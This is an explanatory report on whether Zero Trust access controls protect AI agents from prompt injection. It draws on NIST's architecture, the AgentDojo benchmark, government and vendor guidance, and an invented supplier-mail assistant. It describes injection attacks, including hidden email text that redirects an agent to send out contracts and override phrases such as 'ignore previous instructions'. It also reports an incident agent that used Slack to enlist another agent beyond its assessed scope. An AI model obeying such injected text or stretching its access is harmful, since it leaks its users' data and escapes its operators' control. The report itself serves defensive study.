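# Does Zero Trust protect AI agents against prompt injection?

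## What Zero Trust checks and what prompt injection does

Zero Trust is an approach to computer security that never treats a request for access as safe just because of where it comes from. An organisation that follows it checks every request, gives each user or program only the access its task needs (least privilege), and plans as though an attacker were already inside. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone writes text that makes an AI model follow their instructions. Companies now connect AI models to their mailboxes, files and payment systems, and tend to protect them with the security approach they already have. In a request for information in the Federal Register (2026), the US standards agency NIST noted that some organisations were already applying least privilege and Zero Trust designs to these AI systems, while others used newer methods made for AI. Whether this protects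 against prompt injection depends on what Zero Trust checks and what the attack changes.

### The tenets and the path of a request

Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, set out the approach for US federal agencies and for anyone else planning a network. NIST numbers the document SP 800-207. They were writing against an older habit. Organisations used to put a firewall around the internal network and trust whatever was inside it, so an attacker who got past the wall could wander from machine to machine. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was already arguing against this in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the name. Rose and colleagues give seven tenets, here shortened:

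1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource to protect.
2. All communication gets the same protection, whatever network it crosses.
3. A requester gets access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege that the task needs.
4. A dynamic policy settles each request from the state of the requester's identity, application and device, and possibly from behaviour and surroundings.
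5. The organisation monitors the security of all its devices and software.
6. Authentication (who is asking?) and authorisation (may they?) come before any access, and recur while the session lasts.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its systems and traffic, and uses it to improve its policies.

Rose and colleagues call this an ideal and expect some organisations to meet only part of it. The third tenet is also looser than the formal definition of Zero Trust. The definition refers to decisions per request, but the tenet refers to sessions, and they allow that the check on a requester may have happened "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person who opens one database in the morning, but it grows for a program that sends dozens of requests in a minute.

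The policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and the policy enforcement point lets it through or blocks it. For example, when an employee tries to open the human resources database from a company laptop, a small program on the laptop catches the request and forwards it to the decision point, where the policy engine evaluates it. If the engine approves the request, the other part of the decision point, the policy administrator, sets up an encrypted channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. The laptop program and the gateway together form the enforcement point. The channel closes when the work is done, when the session times out, or when the employee fails to log in again when asked.

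The policy engine uses several kinds of information. The request itself names the resource and describes the software making it. A database of requesters supplies their identity, role and privileges, and in some designs a record of past behaviour. Another database records each device's software version, patch level and location. Each resource has its own requirements, such as a second login factor or a ban on foreign network addresses. Threat intelligence feeds add information about current malware and attacks.

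Depending on the organisation, the engine may require every condition to hold, or it may add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold. It can also judge each request alone or against the requester's recent history. Rose and colleagues prefer using the history where the infrastructure allows it. Their example is an HR employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day. If that suddenly becomes more than 100, an engine that considers history may raise an alert, while one that judges each request alone may miss the change because the employee is allowed to open each record.

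The list of facts is open-ended because the fourth tenet allows for other "behavioral and environmental attributes". But the items Rose and colleagues name describe the requester, the device, the resource or the circumstances. None describes what the requester had just been reading, which would have been odd to record for a person at a laptop.

Rose and colleagues used the word "subject" for any requester, including end users, applications and other non-human entities, so their definition covers software. Most of their examples were about people, such as remote staff, contractors, visitors to a conference centre, and an accountant who logs in at midnight from an unknown place. They discussed software agents in a short passage about programs, some of them using AI, that run security systems in place of a human administrator. How such programs should prove their identity was, in their view,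 an open issue. They also foresaw that an attacker who could interact with one of these programs might trick it into doing something the attacker had no right to do, but they proposed no specific remedy for that risk.

### How a model takes in instructions

An AI agent is a model that uses tools and data to choose and carry out steps towards a goal. The Australian Signals Directorate and five other government security agencies list an agent's parts in their May 2026 guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*: a large language model, external tools, external data sources, memory, and a planning procedure. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts work together. The user types a request. The model reasons about it and issues a tool call, a structured request to outside software, for example to read a specific file or send text to a specific address. The software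 carries out the call and returns a result, which the model reads. The model and software repeat this exchange until the model gives a final answer.

The model reads everything as one sequence of text: the developer's standing instructions, then the user's request, then the contents of each email or web page that a tool has returned. David C contrasts this with databases in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Attackers once took over databases by typing commands into web forms. The fix was to send the database its command and the visitor's input separately, so that it could never execute the input. A language model has no such separation. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens so far, whoever wrote them. Developers can put markers around outside content or train a model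 to give the user's words priority. This helps by changing how the model tends to respond, but it doesn't create an enforced boundary between instructions and outside content.

Prompt injection exploits the missing boundary. In direct injection, the attacker is the user, who types something meant to override the developer's instructions. In indirect injection, the attacker never touches the system but plants instructions in something the agent will later read, without the user's knowledge. David C gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The Australian guidance describes a phishing email that causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

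Direct and indirect injection pose different problems for access control. A direct attacker usually has an account with limits, while an indirect attacker may have no account and works through someone else's access. Ma and colleagues therefore place the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads, with the user on the trusted side. They add that the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it. The rest of the discussion covers indirect injection and uses "untrusted content" to mean anything an agent reads that an attacker could have written.

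### Hardy's compiler

A confused deputy is a program that someone has induced to misuse its own privileges. Security engineers had this term long before there were language models. It comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a three-page story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers also wanted the compiler to record statistics in a file in its own directory, SYSX, so they gave it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

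A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for its debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler held a licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some people might have a legitimate reason to send output there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but then somebody would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. In his account, the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler received its licence. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the customer who ran it and the company that had licensed it, and it could not specify which authority it was using for a given file. Tymshare added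 a command for switching between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two.

Hardy proposed using capabilities, references that both identify a file and grant permission to use it. The company would give the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have to supply one for the debugging output, because a file name alone would no longer be enough to open a file.

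A confused deputy is a program that someone gets to use its privileges on their behalf when they lack those privileges themselves. The Australian guidance applies the term to agents. In its scenario, an attacker uses a procurement agent with broad access to change contracts and approve payments, and the audit logs look normal because the trusted agent took every action. The analogy is good but understates the newer problem. Tymshare's customer could change where the compiler wrote but not what its job was, whereas an email can give an agent a new job. According to David C, developers can fix a classical confused deputy but can only reduce the risk with language models, which he calls "inherently confusable".

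### The supplier-mail assistant

This report uses one invented example from here on. A company gives an employee in purchasing an AI assistant that can read the employee's mailbox, read a shared drive of 5,000 files, and send mail to anyone. The employee asks it to answer today's supplier emails and attach the current price list. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to send the company's contract files to an outside address.

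On an ordinary morning, the assistant lists the day's mail, opens each message, searches the drive for the price list, opens it, and sends the replies. If the hidden text works, the assistant becomes a hijacked agent, meaning one that follows injected instructions while its identity and credentials remain valid. It still does its usual tasks, but it also searches the drive for contracts, opens them, and sends one extra email. All the extra steps use tools the assistant already has for its proper work. The attacker's only request to the company's systems was to deliver an email.

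Enforcement points could stand in front of the mailbox, the drive and the outgoing mail. Their placement matters because, as Rose and colleagues point out, an enforcement point cannot apply any policy beyond its own place in the traffic. They compare it to an airport checkpoint, past which passengers and staff move around and all count as screened. A gateway at the drive can refuse to open a contract, but once it has let the contract through, only a check at the outgoing mail can stop the text from leaving the company. How much the assistant is allowed to do also matters. This morning's task needs only one of the 5,000 files and the addresses of the suppliers who wrote.

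### AgentDojo

Much of the evidence on such cases comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment from ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates four settings: an office workspace with email, calendar and files; the messaging service Slack; a travel agency; and a bank. The settings contain invented data and a total of 74 tools. In each one, an agent receives ordinary user tasks, such as paying the bill in a certain file or booking a well-rated hotel, which can take up to 18 tool calls. Each setting also has injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals and range from sending a harmless email to passing on a security code or emptying an account.

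The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, which gave 629 pairs. For each pair, it plants the attack in content that an outsider could realistically control and that the agent will read during the user's task. The standard attack is a message that addresses the model by name, is signed with the user's name, and claims that another task must be done before the original one.

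AgentDojo reports three scores. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of pairs, each combining a user task with an attacker's goal, in which the agent still completes the user's task. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved. Ordinary code computes all three by inspecting the agent's answer and the state of the mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

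In the first tests, which used models from 2024, every model completed less than 66% of the user tasks even without an attack. Against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, the standard attack succeeded in 47.7% of pairs when it named the user and model correctly. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the rate. In the Slack setting, where outsiders control much of what the agent reads, attacks succeeded 92% of the time.

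One defence they tried resembles least privilege. The model picks the tools it will need before it reads any untrusted content, and can't use any others afterwards. This reduced the attacks' success rate to 7.5%, mostly because many user tasks only require reading, while the attacks require sending or changing something. The defence doesn't help when the tools needed for the task are also enough for the attack, which was true of 17% of the pairs. The supplier-mail assistant would be one of these cases, since it needs both the drive and outgoing mail to answer suppliers with an attachment.

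Later work criticises AgentDojo mainly because its attacks are fixed. Debenedetti and colleagues had themselves warned that it is easy to build a weak defence that stops one particular attack, and they designed AgentDojo so that others could add adaptive attacks, which are made for the defence being tested. Ma and colleagues observe that most papers on defences nevertheless use the fixed texts that come with it. Their own program repeatedly rewrites an injection using only the success rate of earlier versions, and they used it to show that fixed tests often make defences look much better than they are. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, found ready-made template attacks in all five test sets it examined, including AgentDojo. NIST found the same problem when testing models in January 2025. An upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted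 known hijacking attacks far better than its predecessor, but the success rate rose steeply once testers wrote new attacks for it. A low attack success rate on AgentDojo's stock attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety, though a high one is still some evidence of vulnerability.

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded most often when the user named no action and let the content determine it, and less often when the user named the action and left only the details open. "Answer today's supplier emails" falls somewhere between these cases, depending on what the suppliers ask for.

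The scoring is also flawed. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found pairs in which the planted text replaces information the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill, so no agent could complete the task. Elsewhere, the check requires exactly one new message in an inbox, so it fails an agent that sent the right message plus another. When the researchers repaired such cases, GPT-4o's utility under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19% with no change to the model. These errors make agents look less useful than they are and may exaggerate how much useful work a defence loses.

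*SecOPD* (2026), a paper on training models to resist injection, points out that utility and attack success scores can overlap. An agent may answer the supplier and send off the contracts in the same run. Bhagwatkar and colleagues report 50.01% utility and 57.69% attack success for an undefended GPT-4o under the standard attack. These add up to more than 100%, so some runs must have counted for both.

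An attack success rate of zero can also mislead if the model is hesitating rather than resisting the attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 let no attack through under its default instructions, but the records showed that it had often put off payments whose details were vague. The experimenters then added an instruction to act without asking for clarification, so that the test would measure resistance. They also counted an attack as successful if any one of seven wordings worked on a pair, which tests a defence more strictly than a single wording does. Papers can therefore define "attack success on AgentDojo" differently.

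Versions also differ. *SecOPD* uses version 1.2.1, which has 949 pairs, up from the original 629. The whole increase is in the workspace setting, which grew from 240 pairs to 560. *AgentDojo-Inspect*, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's modified copy of the code, corrects some errors in the tasks, and the original now includes most of those corrections.

AgentDojo has no policy enforcement point of its own. Unless a researcher adds a defence, the agent has access to every tool in its setting and every call it makes goes through. The basic attack success rate therefore measures how readily a model follows planted instructions when nothing restricts its tool calls. Only tests that add an organisation's access checks can show what those checks would have stopped.

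## The case that Zero Trust already covers prompt injection

Some security engineers think a company can tolerate a model that often follows injected instructions. Under Zero Trust, they already plan as though an attacker were inside, and they see a hijacked agent as another such attacker. On this view, the company treats the model as compromised from the start and uses controls outside it to limit what it can do, so the model doesn't need to resist injection.

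### The assume-breach argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Attackers can sometimes make a model follow planted instructions, and no developer can rule this out.
2. A model only produces text. It changes something in the company's systems only when other software carries out a tool call.
3. The company can put an enforcement point in front of every tool. Enforcement points run ordinary code, and injected text can't talk ordinary code out of its rules.
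4. The company can write the rules so that even the worst series of calls they permit does damage it can accept.

Therefore the damage from an injection stays within a limit the company chose, whatever the model has read.

Security engineers use "blast radius" for the most damage a compromised agent could do with the access it holds. According to this argument, Zero Trust limits the blast radius without changing the chance that an attack succeeds. The limit is the same whether 5% or 90% of attacks succeed against the model. A company using the more vulnerable model will reach that limit more often, so the rules may also have to limit how many times an action can happen.

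The argument is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on why the agent went wrong. The same limits apply if the model misreads an honest request, or if a developer replaces it with a new version that behaves differently. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, argues in *Zero risk isn't the job* (2026) that an agent that drifts from its user's intent looks exactly like an insider attack. Companies have long had to limit what dishonest employees can do, without knowing in advance who they are.

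Both sides accept the first premise, but the others are less secure. The second has an exception, since a model can do harm through its answer alone, for instance by giving the employee a false bank account number that the employee then pays. The third depends on how the system is built, and it is false if the agent can reach any tool without going through the enforcement point. Most of the dispute is about the fourth, because the rules have to allow the actions the agent needs to do its job, and an attacker may be able to do harm using only those actions.

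### Rules for the supplier-mail assistant

The company in the supplier-mail example could start from default denial, which blocks every tool call unless a policy permits it. It could then permit the assistant to read messages that arrived today, open files in the folder that holds the price list, and send mail to addresses in the purchasing department's supplier register, with attachments only from that folder.

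The assistant reads the hidden text and follows its instructions. It tries to open the contracts, but the drive's gateway blocks it. If someone had left a contract in the price-list folder by mistake, the assistant could open it, but the outgoing mail gateway would block the attacker's address. Neither gateway has to detect the hidden text, so rewording the email doesn't help the attacker.

The details of the rules matter a lot. A natural rule that let the assistant reply to anyone who wrote today would also let it reply to the attacker. The register prevents this unless the attacker controls a real supplier's mailbox. In that case, the assistant could still send the attacker the price list or another supplier's offer from the morning's mail. The fourth premise then depends on whether the company can accept that loss, which is at least much smaller than losing 5,000 files.

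### What governments and cloud companies ask for

The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, makes this case most explicitly, saying that the Zero Trust model of enforcement point and decision point "applies directly to agentic workflows too". In its design, a proxy between the agent and the tools authenticates and authorises every action.

The most official support comes from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They regard AI systems as fundamentally IT systems and tell organisations to handle AI security within their existing frameworks instead of creating a separate discipline. They recommend aligning the controls on agents with Zero Trust principles and with NIST's architecture, and they list Zero Trust among the things an organisation should have in place before it installs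 an agent.

The six agencies want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for each request while the agent runs, which is stricter than NIST's tenet about sessions. In their hypothetical example, the owner of an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up accounts grants it broad access at start-up, and the agent keeps relying on those stored approvals. After an attacker compromises its scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should have needed a new check, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies also recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete and human approval for actions where an error would do serious harm, such as sending data out of the network. They say system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need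 approval.

The agencies don't claim that this is enough. They also recommend filtering out injected text, and they want agents to consider how much to trust each data source as well as the requester. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This fits the assume-breach argument, since choosing a harmless task is one way to limit damage. But it also means that they don't consider Zero Trust sufficient reason to give an agent access to a drive full of contracts. They base their support on general security experience and invented scenarios, not on measurements of how many injections the controls stop.

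SANS and AWS, Amazon's cloud business, issued blunter joint guidance in September 2026. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Eric Johnson of SANS and three AWS specialists write that "the model is never the control," as reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. They warn against relying on a model's standing instructions to show each user only what that user may see, because someone can get the model to ignore them. They would limit the database query to the user's own permissions and filter the results before the model receives them, because a model can't leak a record it never had. This protects records the user isn't allowed to open, but it offers less protection in the case of the purchasing employee, who may be entitled to open the contracts.

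Rittenhouse and Johnson therefore add a policy engine that evaluates each tool call by what it touches and what would happen if it went wrong. They consider denying tool calls by default the most critical pattern in agent security. High-impact actions go to a person even when the system is confident, while low-impact actions run unattended if confidence is high. They also warn against giving any one component all three of access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. The supplier-mail assistant has all three, so the company would have to split its work between components or remove one of the three.

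Monitoring has a smaller part in this plan, at least at first. Rittenhouse and Johnson advise companies to start with the riskiest agents and record at least 30 days of each agent's activity before tuning any alarms. The riskiest agents are therefore running before their alarms are tuned. Help Net Security says default denial works during that period, even if the model is misbehaving.

AWS already sells such an engine. In its Bedrock AgentCore service, a gateway denies calls by default and evaluates each one outside the agent's reasoning, using rules written in a policy language called Cedar. The rules can cover a call's parameters as well as the identity behind it. This matters for the supplier-mail assistant because whether an email is dangerous to send depends on the recipient and the attachment.

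The Cloud Security Alliance makes the claim more cautiously. In *The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), it applies established Zero Trust principles to agents and expects security teams to be able to do this with tools they already own.

OpenAI regards Zero Trust as a familiar part of deploying AI securely, but the industry is still extending many such frameworks to suit agents. AWS likewise says that agent security can build on existing frameworks, but that they need additions. AWS and Google have an interest in the answer, since both sell the kind of services they recommend.

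### Least agency

Much of what these organisations would add is called least agency, a term from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. Least privilege limits what an identity can reach, and least agency also limits what each tool may do, how often and where. In the examples from jc-aiwiki's notes on Anthropic's security guide, a database tool is limited to read-only queries, and an email summariser cannot send or delete emails.

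Resilient Cyber, a newsletter whose author belongs to OWASP's agentic security initiative, puts more weight on limiting the agent's autonomy. It recommends giving the agent a query form with fixed fields instead of letting it write its own database queries, so the agent has less to decide. It gives the example of an agent that can read a customer database and send email. Both permissions may be correct, but an injection can make the agent use them together to email the records out.

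Clinton takes the principle to mean granting the narrowest capability that still completes the task. If a company fears that an agent will delete its production database, it should remove the delete action from the agent's tools. For an email agent that also reads web search results, he suggests letting it write drafts and leaving a person to send them. Under that rule, the supplier-mail assistant could still prepare the contract email, but the email would stay in the drafts folder until the employee read it. The drawback is that the employee has to check every reply carefully.

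### Google's refund agent

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, 2026) presents a working example, with code, of an agent that handles returns for a shop. The agent reads a customer's request, writes a short Python program to work out any deduction, enters the refund in a database and sends a receipt. In the attack, a customer with a $149 order tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000, approve the transaction and run a program that prints the host computer's environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. This is direct injection, but limits on the agent's actions work the same way when the malicious instructions arrive in someone else's email.

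Saboo and Dong assume that the attack may fool the model, and they put three layers around it.

The first layer signs database writes. Each agent has its own cryptographic key, and the database accepts a new entry only with a valid signature from the agent named in it. The published check verifies that the signature matches the entry, but not that the amount is appropriate. If the fooled agent signs a $10,000 refund, the signature is valid and the database accepts the entry. This layer therefore only records the payment, with proof of which agent made it. It protects against someone changing a $149 entry to $10,000 directly in the database, because the signature would no longer match and the next audit would raise an alert.

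The second layer isolates the code that the agent writes. The Python program runs in a container with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit. gVisor, which runs between the container and the host's operating system, blocks forbidden operations. The attacker's program would find the container's variables instead of the host's, and it couldn't send them anywhere. This isolation doesn't affect the refund, which the agent enters through the database.

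The third layer, a gateway, stops the payment. It applies fixed rules to incoming text and to database commands. One rule searches for six phrases typical of attacks, including "ignore previous instructions". The customer's message begins "Ignore all previous instructions", and the extra word means that the list, as printed, would miss it. Another rule blocks any update to the orders table that doesn't contain the figure 149.00, so it blocks the agent's attempt to enter 10,000. This clearly illustrates the assume-breach argument, because the rule works no matter how the customer persuaded the model.

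The rule is crude, however. It checks for the characters "149.00" anywhere in the command, so a refund of $10149.00 would pass. It would also block a correct refund of $120 after a deduction, although calculating deductions is part of the agent's job. A production system would read the amount as a number and compare it with the stored price of the order. These faults in the sample code are easy to fix, but they show how much the fourth premise depends on the care of whoever writes the rules.

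Even a correct limit would let through a $149 refund for goods that arrived intact. A shop with human staff already carries that risk, and the argument is only that Zero Trust keeps the loss to that size. Saboo and Dong include four automated tests of the gateway's rules, but they don't report an attack success rate or how many legitimate refunds the rules would block, so their example illustrates the mechanism without measuring how well it works.

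### Anthropic's guide and its test for controls

Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026) calls Zero Trust a proven foundation but says its principles "need new shape" for agents. It calls for cryptographic identities, permissions for each task, protection for an agent's memory against planted content, and a defence that reacts as fast as an automated attacker. It also warns that traditional access controls won't stop an agent from misusing permissions it legitimately holds. Anthropic therefore supports the plan to contain a compromised agent but doesn't think the controls companies already run will do it.

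The guide sorts controls into three levels, which Anthropic's summary names Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. A sentence quoted from the guide in Pomerium's *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026) names them Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced, so "Advanced" can mean the middle level or the top one. According to Pomerium, which sells access-control software, the lowest level requires cryptographic identities, short-lived tokens and denying access by default, and a permanent password for a service no longer qualifies. At the middle level, access decisions take account of circumstances such as the time and the sensitivity of the data. Only the top level requires a new decision for every action, and Pomerium describes that level as aspirational for most organisations. The six agencies recommend a decision for each request without dividing their advice into levels.

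The guide chooses between controls by whether they make an attack impossible or just tedious. According to jc-aiwiki, the reasoning is that an automated attacker can keep trying indefinitely and pays almost nothing per attempt, so obstacles that only slow it down, such as rate limits, unusual port numbers and login codes sent by text message, lose their value. Expiring tokens and network paths that don't exist pass the test. When in doubt, the guide prefers a control that removes a capability to one that throttles it.

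Diffuser's *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* objects that attackers have budgets, because they pay for the text their models process. This is a fair correction to "unlimited", and a control that raises the price will deter some attackers. But raising the price helps less against prompt injection, where one successful email can be enough and a program can do the rewording, as Ma and colleagues showed.

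Google's gateway contains both kinds of control. The phrase list barely makes an attack tedious, while a correctly written refund limit makes a $10,000 payment through that route impossible. But the result of the test depends on the attack. Token expiry stops a thief who tries a stolen token next week, but it doesn't stop an injected instruction, which arrives while the agent's token is still valid. Rate limits are also better than the test suggests. They can't prevent the first bad email, but they can prevent the next thousand, which helps limit the blast radius. Resilient Cyber counts them among the hard boundaries, meaning controls that the surrounding system enforces whatever the model decides.

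Resilient Cyber also raises a practical difficulty with the claim that Zero Trust already covers prompt injection: many companies haven't finished implementing it. The US government's maturity model has four stages, and the newsletter's author, who worked for years in federal security, thinks most organisations are still between the early stages, Traditional and Initial. If this one practitioner's estimate is roughly right, many companies are connecting agents to networks that lack the enforcement points the third premise requires.

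### How well a company can know the blast radius

Clinton says Anthropic's reviewers estimate the damage an agent could do by asking what untrusted content it reads, what it can do and for whom, how bad the worst outcome would be, and whether the company would see it happen. He considers restricting outgoing traffic the strongest control against prompt injection. All traffic from the agent's environment passes through a proxy that the agent can't reconfigure, and the proxy allows only destinations the company has chosen. An injected agent may still collect secrets, but it can't send them anywhere the attacker controls. For the supplier-mail assistant, the allowed destinations would have to cover email recipients as well as websites, since its job is to send mail to outsiders.

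One of his cases tests the estimate itself. Anthropic built an agent to help with security incidents. It could read production logs, use Slack and draft a report, and it read no content from outside the company. The worst outcome the reviewers could construct was some mildly sensitive log lines appearing in a restricted channel. In November 2025 Anthropic replaced the model, Claude Opus 4, with Claude Opus 4.5 and changed nothing else. During an incident, the agent then found the cause before any person arrived and used Slack to ask another agent with access to the code to write a fix. A person reviewed the change before it reached production.

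Clinton takes this as evidence that the controls worked, and in the most important sense they did, because the agent couldn't alter production without human review. But the reviewers had assessed Slack as a place to post messages, and it also gave the agent a way to reach another agent's permissions. He concludes that companies should limit access and actions without relying on what they believe today's model can't do. Nobody was attacking the agent, and the account is a company's report on its own product, so the case is weak evidence of how the controls would fare against an injection.

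Companies are also granting agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. It reports that better training and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but that the possible damage grows with each extension of access. Anthropic's developers now routinely let Claude work with enough access to take down an internal service, which the company would have refused to allow a year earlier.

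## The case that a hijacked agent passes every access check

The rules in the supplier-mail example stopped the contract email because someone at the company had decided beforehand that this assistant never needs a contract. If its work required contracts, the same gateways would let the attacker's request through, because it would come from the real assistant, which would have permission. Anthropic acknowledges this limit in its Zero Trust guide.

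An access check compares facts about the requester and the resource with a policy. A prompt injection changes only the reason for the request, not those facts, and the check doesn't cover the reason. A policy that allows a request when the employee wants it therefore also allows the identical request when an attacker wants it. Tighter permissions reduce the number of requests an attacker can make this way, but an agent that wasn't allowed any requests couldn't do any work.

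### The contract request, check by check

Suppose the purchasing employee often has to compare a supplier's offer with the existing contract. The company therefore lets the assistant open contracts and, because new suppliers write every week, email any address. The hidden text is an instruction to open one contract and email it out. For that request, the table goes through each kind of information that Rose and colleagues list for a policy engine.

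| Check | What the policy engine compares | Why the hijacked assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The requester's key or certificate with the company's register | The assistant itself makes the request, with its own key |
| Device state | Software versions, patches and integrity of the machine | The attack is text in an email and changes no software |
| Fresh credentials | The token's age and validity | The assistant received the token this morning, for this task |
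| Role | The privileges of a purchasing assistant | They include opening contracts and sending mail |
| Resource | The conditions for opening a contract, such as an approved network | The assistant runs where it always runs |
| Threat intelligence | Known malware and hostile addresses | The attacker wrote a new text and registered a new address |

Every answer in the table is correct. Nobody forged a key or stole a token, and the answers would be the same if the employee really had asked for the contract. Resilient Cyber likewise calls the access controls "technically correct" in its example of an agent that emails out customer records.

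More frequent checks don't change the outcome. Making a new decision for each request, as the six government agencies recommend, would catch a token that the company had revoked a minute earlier, but the hijacked assistant passes the second check for the same reasons as the first. The company could require a second login factor for contracts, but this doesn't help if the assistant can supply the factor by itself. An approval request on the employee's phone would involve a person, but the employee expects the assistant to be opening files this morning and may approve the request without looking closely.

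Only the requester's history might change the decision. An engine that uses it could react if an assistant that usually opens two contracts in a morning opened forty. The engine would have much less evidence of a problem if the attacker wanted a single contract.

The narrower rules from the earlier example would block this request. But the agent could still leak a competitor's offer to a supplier whose mailbox the attacker controls, and that message would pass every check in the table.

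### Who is asking, and whose wish it is

Rose and colleagues say Zero Trust aims to let authorised subjects reach the data while excluding all others, whom they equate with attackers. This works well when the attacker has to make the request. But a hijacked agent is an authorised subject following an attacker's instructions, a case this division doesn't account for.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, calls authentication necessary but insufficient. It argues that a system must also establish whose authority an agent is using, and for what task. It recommends keeping separate records of who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from.

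In the supplier-mail case, the first record shows only authorised steps. The employee gave the assistant a task, the company gave it access to the tools, and the assistant called them. The attacker appears only in the second record, as the writer of an email. The mailbox belongs in both records because the assistant needs permission to read it and its messages may contain instructions. Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorisation, in which outside text makes the agent act with the user's authority. Agentic Mesh's *Anthropic's Zero Trust Agents*, a newsletter article that also promotes its publishers' book, makes the same point for companies. Authentication establishes which agent is acting, but the company still has to decide whether the action belongs to the current task.

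One might hope to solve this by checking the user's permissions as well as the agent's. That does work for an ordinary confused deputy, as a formal definition shows. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) writes **R** for the set of permitted pairs of requester and resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, target) ∉ **R** but (agent, target) ∈ **R**,

that is, when the agent may open something that its user may not. In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent looks it up with its own, higher privileges. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks an agent to install a security patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.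 In both cases, a gateway that also checked the person's rights would refuse.

The same gateway would let the contract request through. The purchasing employee and the assistant may both open contracts, so both pairs are in **R**, and by this definition the attack isn't a confused deputy attack. The formula doesn't include the attacker, who isn't the logged-in user. *Silent Egress* (2026), a paper on agents that leak data after reading a web page, explains that a traditional confused deputy makes it unclear whom the program is serving, while an injected agent makes it unclear what that person intended. The company knows that the assistant works for the purchasing employee, but it can't tell from the request whether the employee wanted this contract sent to this address.

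### The NCSC's argument

David C's post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives the deeper reason a company can't expect the model to settle this. He wrote it for security engineers, and had noticed that many of them assumed prompt injection was like SQL injection and could be fixed in a similar way. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to databases.

Suppose a website lets visitors look up a supplier by name. A carelessly written program pastes the visitor's text into a database command that searches for that name. A visitor can then type a name, a character that ends the name, and a second command that deletes the supplier table. The database receives one string and executes both commands.

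A parameterised query prevents this. The program sends the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately to fill the blank. The database treats any text it receives this way as a value to search for, so if a visitor types the deletion command, the database looks for a supplier with that name. This fully protects that query from injection, and it doesn't depend on recognising malicious text.

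The cure works because a database handles commands and values differently, and engineers can enforce that difference. David C compares it with a feature of ARM processors that tags memory by its purpose. A language model doesn't inherently make such a distinction. In his view, detectors of injected text, special training and markers around outside content all try to impose one.

The two cases also differ because a supplier's email needs to influence what the assistant does, whereas a visitor's text never needs to influence which command the database executes. If the supplier asks for the price list for valves, the assistant should send it. An assistant that treated every email purely as a value, as the database treats a visitor's text, couldn't answer the mail.

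David C prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy that nobody can fully repair. Programmers could repair Hardy's compiler because they knew which line wrote statistics for the company and which wrote debugging output for the customer. After Tymshare added its command for switching authorities, the compiler could open the debugging file on the customer's authority alone, and a request for the billing file would then fail. An agent has no such lines to correct, because the same model produces the call that opens the price list and the call that opens the contract, depending on the text it has read. Switching authorities wouldn't help either, since the assistant uses the employee's authority for both.

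He is writing about current models, and he thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent prompt injection the way they can prevent SQL injection. He bases this on how the models work and doesn't offer it as a proof.

David C's practical advice overlaps with the assume-breach argument. He tells designers to expect the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit the agent's actions with ordinary code. He also mentions a rule under which a model's privileges drop to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. He is wary of products that claim to stop prompt injection and wants the people who own the risk to understand that some of it will remain. He says a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

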